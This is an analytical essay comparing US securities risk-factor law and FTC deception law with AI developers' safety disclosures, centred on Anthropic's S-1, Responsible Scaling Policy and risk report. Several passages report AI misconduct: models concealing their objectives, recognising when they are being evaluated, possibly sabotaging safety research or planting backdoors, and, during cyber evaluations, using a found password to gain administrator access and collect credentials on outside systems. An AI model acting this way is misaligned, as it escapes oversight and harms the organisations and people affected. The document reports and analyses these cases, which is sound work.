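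Such a company can still rely on the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine. The Securities Law Blog explains that, under this doctrine, a forecast in an offering document is not misleading if it comes with adequate warnings about specific risks. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) adds that private companies can use the doctrine too, though the exact standard varies between courts. Judges have not let companies use it to hide what they know. In a 1996 case about partnerships sold by Prudential Securities, Judge Milton Pollack compared this to a hiker warning a companion about a possible ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

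In *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, Rose says that companies going public don't share their projections with investors generally, and finds this unsurprising because the safe harbor excludes IPOs. Investors can therefore get less information when companies lack legal protection for their projections.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins thinks the fear of lawsuits has also produced too many warnings. In February 2026 he said that companies could concentrate on more distinctive risks if they did not have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency" to guard against hindsight litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes two of his ideas: a public repository of common hazards, such as natural disasters, that companies could refer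 to without repeating them, and a new safe harbor for companies that don't explain how certain publicized events affect them. These would shorten the lists, but companies would still have to decide how much to reveal about their own problems, the subject of most of the litigation so far.

### Warning about something that has already happened

Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. Among other things, they must show that the company made a material misstatement or left out a fact whose absence made its words misleading, and that it did so knowingly or with extreme recklessness. Most of the important rulings come early in a case, when the company asks the court to dismiss the complaint. Judges assume that the investors' factual allegations are true and ask whether they would amount to fraud. A ruling for the investors at this stage lets the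 case continue but doesn't establish that the company deceived anyone.

In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in Google+, its social network, that had exposed users' private profile data to outside developers for three years. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of people were affected but couldn't be sure, because its logs covered only two weeks. Google's legal and policy staff warned executives in a memo that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest". In April Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed a quarterly report that referred investors to the previous year's risk factors, which warned that privacy concerns could damage the business, and said there had been "no material changes" to them. Alphabet repeated that statement in July. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October, and Alphabet's share price fell.

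The Ninth Circuit, in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), let investors sue over the two quarterly reports. The court hears federal appeals from California and other western states, so its rulings matter to many AI companies. The judges reasoned that a warning about what "could" or "may" happen can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing either report. The judges replied that Google's business depended on trust, and that fixing the bug did not remove the consequences of three years of exposure or the other security weaknesses described in the memo.

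Alphabet could have written the same warning honestly. The judges contrasted the company with Tesla, which had defeated a similar claim because it had told investors it had already experienced the kind of production problems it was warning about.

Two years later, the Ninth Circuit went further in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on more than thirty million Facebook users through a personality quiz that only about 250,000 people had taken. Facebook employees raised concerns in September 2015, and that December an executive told the firm it had broken Facebook's rules. Facebook's February 2017 annual report nevertheless described improper access to user data as something that "could" harm its business. When the full story broke in March 2018, Facebook's shares lost nearly 18% in a week.

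Two of the three judges held that the investors had adequately alleged a misleading statement, because Facebook presented the risk as "purely hypothetical" after it had occurred. The statement could be misleading even if Facebook didn't know in February 2017 that its reputation had suffered. The judges also rejected Facebook's appeal to the safe harbor. Facebook had disclosed that hackers had attacked its systems before, but general statements about cyberattacks did not acknowledge the particular misuse of data it knew about. Judge Bumatay dissented on this point, reading the report as a warning about possible damage to the business and not as a claim that Facebook had had no significant breaches.

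The judges in effect disagreed about whether a warning implies an assurance. Most prospective tenants who are told that the boiler could fail would assume that it is working now, and the majority's reading fits that inference. Bumatay's reading also has some force, because professional investors know that lawyers wrote the many pages of warnings they read and may not infer much about the present from any one warning.

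Facebook, which had lost in the Ninth Circuit, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to settle the matter. In the question the Court agreed to consider, Facebook described a three-way split among the appeals courts. By its account, the Sixth Circuit didn't require companies to disclose past occurrences of a risk, six other courts required it if the company knew that the event would harm the business, and the Ninth Circuit was an "outlier". The federal government, including lawyers from the SEC, took the investors' side in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*. In November 2024, sixteen days after hearing the arguments, the Court dismissed the appeal in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) as "improvidently granted", without saying which appeals court was right.

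Lower courts have since narrowed the rule in some respects. SunPower, a solar company, warned in 2021 that defective components could lead to warranty claims. In January 2022 it announced that it would replace cracking connectors, at an estimated cost of $27 million. Investors sued, but in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed their claim because they had not plausibly alleged that anyone at SunPower knew about the defect when it issued the warnings. A risk "materializes" only when the company knows of it, according to Alston & Bird's *Risk Factors Are Forward-Looking by Design* (2026). That is fair to a company surprised by a problem, but it also means that a company that tests less has less knowledge for investors to use against it.

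The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has distinguished between kinds of warnings. In 2025 it partially revived a suit against the exercise company Peloton (Mondaq, *Second Circuit Partially Revives Putative Securities Fraud Class Action Against Fitness Company*). Peloton had warned of excess inventory, but investors alleged that unsold goods were already piling up at ports when it did. But the court rejected a similar claim in *Smith v. The Gap, Inc* (May 2026). Gap had overestimated demand for plus-size clothes at its Old Navy stores and had to sell the surplus cheaply. Its annual reports had warned that it might misjudge demand and have to discount stock.

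The court saw no deception because every clothing retailer faces that risk, and Gap had acknowledged that it had happened before and never suggested the risk was only hypothetical. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Complaint Challenging Company's Risk Disclosures* (2026) says that reasonable investors "read boilerplate as boilerplate."

This is a sensible description of readers, but it creates an awkward incentive. The SEC discourages generic warnings, yet a warning so generic that nobody takes it to be about the present is less likely to mislead anyone. Suppose an AI developer's testers had caught a model sabotaging its own evaluations. Under *Gap*, the developer might well be safer with a sentence about the unpredictability of AI systems than with a detailed warning about sabotage that left out the test results. Reporting the results would be safest,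 but that may be what the company least wants to do.

Companies can also try to remove the hidden assurance with a disclaimer. Soon after the Alphabet ruling, Morrison & Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advised them to consider stating that a warning doesn't mean the risk hasn't already happened. The law firm also advised against claiming that there had been "no material changes" when a risk had come about, which would be false. The disclaimer may help in court, but it doesn't tell investors which of the listed risks, if any, have already happened.

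How the safe harbor applies to these warnings remains contested. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered a claim that the toy company Funko had warned of inventory problems as a future risk when it already had them. The court held that the safe harbor did not protect the warning because it allegedly gave a false impression of the company's present condition. Roberts (2026), in *Growing Exceptions, Shrinking PSLRA Safe Harbor*, objected that nearly every lawsuit over a forecast alleges that the company concealed some present fact, so little would remain of the safe harbor if that were enough to defeat it. Roberts is a defense lawyer, but his objection is serious. He was writing about the original opinion, which the court amended on September 2, 2026 (*Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc*, 2026).

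### Half-truths and opinions

The cases so far concern what a company implied when it spoke. A company that doesn't mention a subject is usually in a better position under Rule 10b-5. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil containing close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5%, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

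Investors argued that a separate SEC rule, Item 303, had required Macquarie to disclose the cap as a known trend. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that failing to make a required disclosure is not enough for a private suit under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5. That part forbids omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so investors must first identify a statement. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth if he says to his parents that he had dessert, while saying nothing would be a pure omission.

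Investors can still sue over half-truths, and the SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules. The Court also pointed out that Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement a company files when it offers securities, does create liability for leaving out required facts. Investors suing under Section 11 don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company going public therefore has less protection from lawsuits over its forecasts and omissions than one that only files an annual report.

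The leading case on opinions also arose under Section 11. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. It said in its registration statement that it believed its contract arrangements complied with the law. The federal government later sued, alleging that the company had received illegal kickbacks. Investors said Omnicare's statement was false, and that one of the company's own lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried a "heightened risk" of liability.

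The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. For example, a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market has made a false statement if a competitor's have higher resolution, even if she didn't know. Her statement would have been true if she had said she believed they had the highest resolution, as long as she did believe it.

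A company can still be liable for a statement that begins "we believe" if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or if a fact contained in it is false. The Court also held that a reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the company formed it. Morgan Lewis' *Omnicare Decision Clarifies Grounds for Section 11 Liability* quotes the Court's example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect the company to have made some legal inquiry, so it could mislead them by not disclosing that it had made none. A company needn't disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, because reasonable investors know that opinions often rest on mixed evidence. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had left out something that mattered.

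The reasoning fits AI safety claims closely. If a developer wrote in a registration statement that it believed the risk of catastrophic misuse was very low, investors could reasonably assume that it had done serious testing. The developer would be vouching for having a basis for its opinion, without guaranteeing that the opinion was correct. It could therefore be wrong about the risk without having misled investors, but it would be more likely to be liable if it had skipped the tests or relied on an evaluation it had found to be broken.

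### Do investors learn anything?

It is easier to study whether risk disclosures inform investors than to study how people read AI safety frameworks, because investors trade on what they learn. Kravet and Muslu (2013), in *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions*, counted the sentences with risk-related words in US companies' annual reports and measured how the count changed from year to year. When a company added more of these sentences, its share price became more volatile, trading rose, and analysts' revised forecasts differed more from one another. Kravet and Muslu concluded that the disclosures made investors see more risk. The pattern was weaker where a company's changes departed from those of its industry, and they took this as some support for critics who call company-level warnings boilerplate.

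Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2014) were more positive in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*. They studied the risk factor sections that the SEC began requiring in annual reports in 2005. Companies facing greater risk wrote more and devoted more of the section to the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. Investors appeared to use the information when pricing shares, and the gap in knowledge between better- and worse-informed investors was smaller after companies disclosed more. Campbell and colleagues thought the evidence supported the SEC's requirement.

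Both studies mostly measured how much companies wrote. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific the risk factors were in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*. They used software to find names of people, places and organizations, dates, and amounts of money, then calculated how much of the risk section these made up. Markets reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' underlying risk. The measure is crude, since a company can name a city and a date without disclosing anything important. Still, the result is good evidence that the details the SEC asks for are useful to professional readers.

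None of these studies is an experiment. A company in trouble may add warnings and report bad results in the same document, so it is hard to tell which one investors are reacting to. The studies compare similar companies and adjust for other news, but this only partly solves the problem.

Investors may also miss information that companies do disclose. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the wording of US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with earlier versions. Companies that made larger changes later had lower returns, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Yet share prices did not react when the reports were published. A portfolio that bet against companies that changed their wording and bought those that didn't earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models would predict. If investors with money at stake overlook a rewritten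 warning, readers of a safety framework probably will too.

Risk factors also appear to have become less informative. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that after the 2008 financial crisis, markets responded less than before to warnings about companies' difficulty in raising money. Companies have more reason to keep a published warning than to delete it when the danger passes. If a warning is never removed, investors eventually can't tell from it whether the danger has grown.

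Making the warnings compulsory seems to have had mixed effects. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) compared the years when companies included risk factors in annual reports voluntarily, to gain safe harbor protection, with the years after 2005. In the voluntary period, companies at greater risk of lawsuits disclosed more risks, revised the wording more often and wrote more readably. Once the SEC required risk factors, other companies improved and the difference narrowed. But investors had learned more about the high-risk companies' actual risk from their warnings when those warnings were voluntary. Legal protection can therefore encourage better disclosure, at least from companies that expect to need it.

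Judges and regulators may nevertheless reward long or boilerplate warnings, contrary to the law's stated aims. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, examined court rulings on whether companies' cautions were good enough for the safe harbor, along with SEC staff comments on risk factors. Longer warnings and more boilerplate ones were less likely to be found inadequate. Lawyers who advise a company to add another generic paragraph are therefore probably giving good advice, even though Hope, Hu and Lu's results suggest that a specific one would serve investors better.

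Companies' warnings about AI are following the same pattern. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. Many warnings were generic or gave little detail about how the company was reducing the risk. Most of these companies use AI but don't build the most capable models, so the study is better evidence of how quickly a new warning spreads than of what an AI developer would disclose.

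Risk factors work best for professional readers who can compare companies and trade on small differences. Safety frameworks are subject to weaker rules and have a wider audience, including many people who can't protect themselves by selling shares.

| | Risk factors in US securities filings | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Investors deciding whether to buy, hold or sell | Customers, researchers, officials, employees and the public |
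| Duty to publish | SEC rules require material risks in prospectuses and most annual reports | Companies began voluntarily; California and the European Union now require some of the content |
| Liability | Investors and the SEC can sue over false statements and half-truths; in a registration statement, investors can also sue over missing required facts without proving intent | Depends on the law that applies to the statement and who relied on it; a framework has no equivalent of Section 11 |
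| Duty to update | Companies revise them in annual reports and add material changes in quarterly ones; the safe harbor itself creates no duty to update a forecast | Mostly follows the company's own policy, plus any duty under the new AI laws |
| Outside checking | SEC staff may review and comment; auditors do not give an opinion on whether the warnings are adequate | Varies by company; Anthropic pays for a yearly check on its procedures but requires outside review of its risk reports only in limited circumstances |

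## What did Anthropic tell investors that its safety policy does not?

Anthropic now publishes both kinds of document, so readers can compare how it describes the same dangers to two audiences. On October 26, 2026, it made public its S-1, the registration form a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares, which includes a prospectus for investors. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and the August risk report were already online, and they cover most of the dangers in the prospectus. The prospectus mainly adds what those dangers could cost the company, including lawsuits, lost customers and damage too large to insure. In November, Anthropic also told investors that it had met one of the RSP's capability thresholds, apparently before announcing this anywhere else.

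### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. But Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, used 50,400 words for its own risk factors, so length alone isn't a sign of unusual candor about AI. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida cited in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News, 2026).

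By Ortutay's count, risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. That is at most about 15% of the document, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. The difference doesn't mean that SpaceX warned investors less about AI, because a company could cover human extinction in one paragraph and use many pages for risks unrelated to AI.

Most news coverage led with Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is more guarded. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by others, and makes the danger conditional on a lack of appropriate safeguards. On a literal reading, Anthropic confirms that people have raised concerns but does not confirm the risk itself. Mowshowitz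 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

He is right about that sentence, but Anthropic is more direct in others. It writes that "there is a risk" of AI systems taking harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". It also says its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. That statement describes its current products, and Anthropic would have no excuse if it were false.

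### The same dangers for two audiences

The table compares warnings from the S-1 with version 3.4 of the RSP and the August risk report. The S-1 warnings appear as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and by Ortutay and Mills.

| Danger | Document | Whose loss? | How likely? | What does Anthropic undertake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models misbehave in internal use | S-1 | Anthropic's: its research, its systems and its control of the models | "Could" happen | Nothing in the warning |
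| | RSP and risk report | Everyone's: higher odds of a later global catastrophe | "Low" | To report on the models, its monitoring and the level of risk |
| Alignment becomes harder to measure | S-1 | Anthropic's: it knows less about its own models | "May" happen | Nothing in the warning |
| | RSP and risk report | Everyone's, because the case for safety rests partly on the tests | Possible; the risk report lists it as a limitation | To run systematic alignment assessments and test its own auditing methods |
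| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | S-1 | Anthropic's: incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation | "May" happen | Nothing in the warning |
| | RSP | The victims of a catastrophe | Anthropic expects to keep up but cannot guarantee it | To keep its current protections at least as strong |

Misbehavior by Claude inside Anthropic matters because Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. In the S-1, Anthropic warns that misaligned models "could undermine that work", introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or the training of future models, or operate outside its controls. All of these risks have close counterparts in the company's August risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the eight pathways to catastrophe that the company considered there, including sabotaged safety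 research, hidden backdoors in code, poisoned training data and a rogue copy of a model running inside the company.

Investors reading the S-1 and safety researchers reading the RSP therefore learn about much the same failures. The S-1 presents them as damage to a business that depends on its software, while the RSP treats them as important because sabotage could "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

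Of the two accounts, only the risk report rates the likelihood. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, according to a review on a cybersecurity blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that the company thought its individual claims would support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. He rejects some of those claims, including that the eight pathways cover enough of what could go wrong, but he would also have chosen "low".

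That rating applies only to models Anthropic had by mid-July. Nolan notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. This is compatible with the rating because Amodei's estimate isn't limited to Anthropic or to today's models. Someone buying shares is betting on the company's future as well as its present, so the "could" in the S-1, which has no likelihood attached, covers years that the "low" in the risk report does not.

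Anthropic is slightly blunter with investors about measuring alignment. In its S-1, it tells them that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". In the risk report, it lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", meaning that models may realize more often than it thinks that they are being tested. Anthropic may already be making that mistake, whereas the S-1 warning is about a trend that could get worse. Mowshowitz thinks the company underestimates how far evaluation awareness undermines its tests, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned.

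Mills reports that Anthropic also told investors in the S-1 that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Mowshowitz, apparently discussing the same episode, adds that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. He cites this as evidence against the company's argument that its monitoring would catch a model behaving badly.

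The third danger in the table is that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Anthropic tells investors that this could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm. The same list can cover an event that kills people and an investigation that embarrasses the company because both would hurt the business. In the RSP, Anthropic says instead that it expects to keep meeting its safety criteria for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic can sincerely expect this and still warn that it might fail, but someone who read only the warning to investors would come away noticeably more worried than someone who read only the RSP.

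Anthropic's voluntary reporting is sometimes more detailed than what it tells investors. It tells investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have circumvented them before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a specific failure, in which one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Anthropic then retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A reader learns much more about the safeguards from that failure than from a general admission that they are imperfect.

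Mowshowitz read both documents closely and seems to have reached a similar view. He had been skeptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing "a lot of new information, some of it rather alarming" that it didn't have to disclose. He considers filings like the S-1 mostly repetitive boilerplate, though some parts are important. This is one reader's judgment, but it suggests that a company doesn't necessarily save its frankest account for the document with the greatest legal liability.

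### The freedom to change course

In the RSP, Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" that it will continually update. The August risk report lists recent changes, two of which redefined capability thresholds. Mowshowitz thinks the new threshold for novel biological weapons is narrower, because it covers only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts. He now takes such policies seriously but not literally. He would expect the company to rewrite a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat a dangerous-looking model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not.

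Anthropic gives investors a more commercial reason for this flexibility. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but won't otherwise slow its development unless the whole industry does. He also says its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

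Probably the most important difference between the documents is how they treat AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The RSP treats it as a capability threshold that calls for some of the policy's strongest protections, because every other danger could then develop very quickly. The S-1 describes it as something Anthropic needs in order to compete. The company never promised to stay below the threshold, so it hasn't contradicted itself. But someone who read only the RSP could think the threshold is a hazard Anthropic might encounter, without realizing that the company is trying to reach it.

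Anthropic also gives different reasons in the two documents for not stopping alone. In the RSP, it argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, which would harm the public, while the loss it describes in the S-1 would fall on the company and its shareholders. Both arguments support the same policy for now, but if a pause turned out to be good for the world and bad for the company, only the S-1 argument would still weigh against it. Anthropic's decision in late November to delay its next model suggests that it will accept at least some loss of this kind, though the delay is short so far.

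### Safety as a source of losses

Anthropic presents its concern for safety as a strength when addressing investors. In a letter in the filing, the founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization", and Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety. In the risk factors, Anthropic also treats its reputation for safety as a source of liability.

Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation", according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Such statements presumably include the RSP and the risk reports. If a criminal used Claude in an attack, a victim's lawyer could quote the company's account of how a model might help. Anthropic describes its public goals and risk reports in the RSP as ways to make itself accountable,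 but in the S-1 it counts being candid about risk as a legal exposure.

Refusing certain customers can also hurt Anthropic's business. In February 2026, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that the company says customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

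This dispute shows investors that Anthropic can lose a very large customer over a limit it adopted on ethical grounds. The dispute isn't a direct consequence of the RSP, whose capability thresholds don't cover surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Anthropic also warns that after a sufficiently bad incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover the harm. The warning is meant for shareholders, who could lose their investment, but it matters at least as much to the victims. If the damage exceeded both the available insurance and the company's assets, some victims would go uncompensated.

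Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, which could hurt the company even if its own models were safe. The RSP discusses the danger that careless rivals pose to the world rather than to Anthropic's sales.

### The threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic has amended the S-1 twice, and both times it changed what it told investors about AI speeding up its own research. The relevant threshold in the RSP is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles compared with the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI.

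Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, for a ninefold improvement. A company that had doubled its rate of progress would then achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a single year. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

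The test is met if Anthropic will "observe or expect" such a doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, traces how the company described its position in successive versions of the filing:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterward, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
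| November 2 | It had already failed to identify an acceleration in time once before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not by the performance of current ones |

On November 2, Anthropic acknowledged that a failure it had described as possible had already happened, which is the kind of change that the Ninth Circuit's rulings on Alphabet and Facebook encourage. On November 10, it also removed the sentence about not having designated any current model. That sentence may still have been literally true, since Anthropic had written the day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. But investors would probably have taken the sentence to mean that Anthropic was still below the threshold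 altogether.

It makes sense to count expected acceleration because benchmark results improve only after researchers have done the work behind them, so a company that waits for the results may apply its safeguards too late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR could examine the data behind that disagreement. In November, as Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

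Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone following the company's safety work there could have missed it, while a prospective shareholder reading the latest filing would have seen it. However, Anthropic didn't tell investors what would change as a result, only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. The RSP is more specific about the company's plans at this threshold, which include comprehensive logs of AI development, new security research, and a risk report reviewed by at least one independent expert. The logs address a danger Anthropic also describes to investors, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work.

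### Who the warnings are for

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic considers how AI could hurt its shareholders but not how its products could harm everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity. Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions that workers may lose their skills. His examples of people who have suffered such harm include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying too much on an algorithm.

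The obvious reply is that a prospectus is written for investors. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that companies must set out the risks clearly so people can decide whether to invest their "hard-earned money". US securities rules require companies to disclose only the risks that are material to that decision. Listing every potential harm to the public would lengthen an already very long document and might make it harder for investors to use.

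The warnings also don't commit Anthropic to anything. It can warn that its safeguards may fall behind without agreeing to slow down. Leaving promises out of a list of risks is reasonable if they are made somewhere else, but in the RSP Anthropic attaches conditions to many of the most important ones.

Anthropic does have a separate document for the public. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public benefit, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work" and that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". Her examples are mostly benefits, such as faster reports on an Ebola outbreak and the discovery of more than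 33,000 serious software flaws. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort rather than results. He proposes an additional "Public Risk Statement", in which the company would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

His proposal is strongest for harms that are serious but not catastrophic. A false accusation against a welfare claimant is unlikely to affect the share price, so a prospectus needn't mention it. It is also far too small a harm for the RSP, which Anthropic deliberately limits to catastrophic risks, leaving other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

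## When does a statement about safety become legally misleading?

Companies make most of their safety statements on websites, in system cards and in interviews, rather than in securities filings. Two kinds of US law apply to these statements wherever they appear. Consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive the people who buy or use their products, and securities fraud law forbids anyone to deceive investors. Under both, the test is how a reasonable person would understand the words, so a company can't escape liability just by saying it meant something else.

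### Deceiving consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception. First, a company must have said, left out or done something that is likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what those consumers buy or do.

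If a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. So if readers can take a safety policy as either a disclosure or an assurance, a company accused of giving a false assurance couldn't defend itself by showing that many careful readers saw only a disclosure. It would have to show that the reassuring reading was unreasonable. The FTC's example of an unreasonable reading is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

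The FTC considers the overall impression a statement gives, so accurate information in the text may not correct a false headline. This makes short summaries risky. On a Transparency Hub page, for example, Anthropic describes outside review of its risk reports more firmly than it does in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic couldn't assume that the RSP corrected the summary, although anyone who challenged the summary would still have to show that the difference mattered to customers.

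Whether a statement is misleading also depends on its audience. The FTC judges an advertisement for a prescription drug by how doctors would understand it, and a supposed cure aimed at the terminally ill by how it would affect them. It would probably assume that readers of a system card for software developers have more technical knowledge than readers of a safety page for parents.

The FTC generally ignores puffery, or exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but context can turn puffery into a claim. It rejected one seller's argument that "electronic miracle" was harmless praise for a television antenna, because the phrase made the seller's other inflated claims more believable. Opinions can mislead consumers on much the same grounds as they can mislead investors. The FTC also presumes that safety claims are material, so it doesn't have to prove that customers cared about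 them.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also doesn't have to prove that consumers were actually injured (Fair, 2019). It can ask a federal court to stop the practice, but since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it can't use that power to recover consumers' money.

Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue under state consumer protection and fraud laws, as Pao, Brien and Quinn explain in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026). These laws mainly protect people as customers. If a criminal used a company's model to hurt someone who had never used it, the victim would have trouble bringing a deception claim over the company's safety policy, because the policy hadn't affected anything the victim bought or did.

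### Privacy policies as promises

The FTC has long treated privacy policies as enforceable promises. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a web-hosting service, of passing on personal information it had told members it would not share without permission. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop, for trying to sell customer information it had promised never to share. The FTC held both companies to what they had written, even though most customers had probably never read the policies closely.

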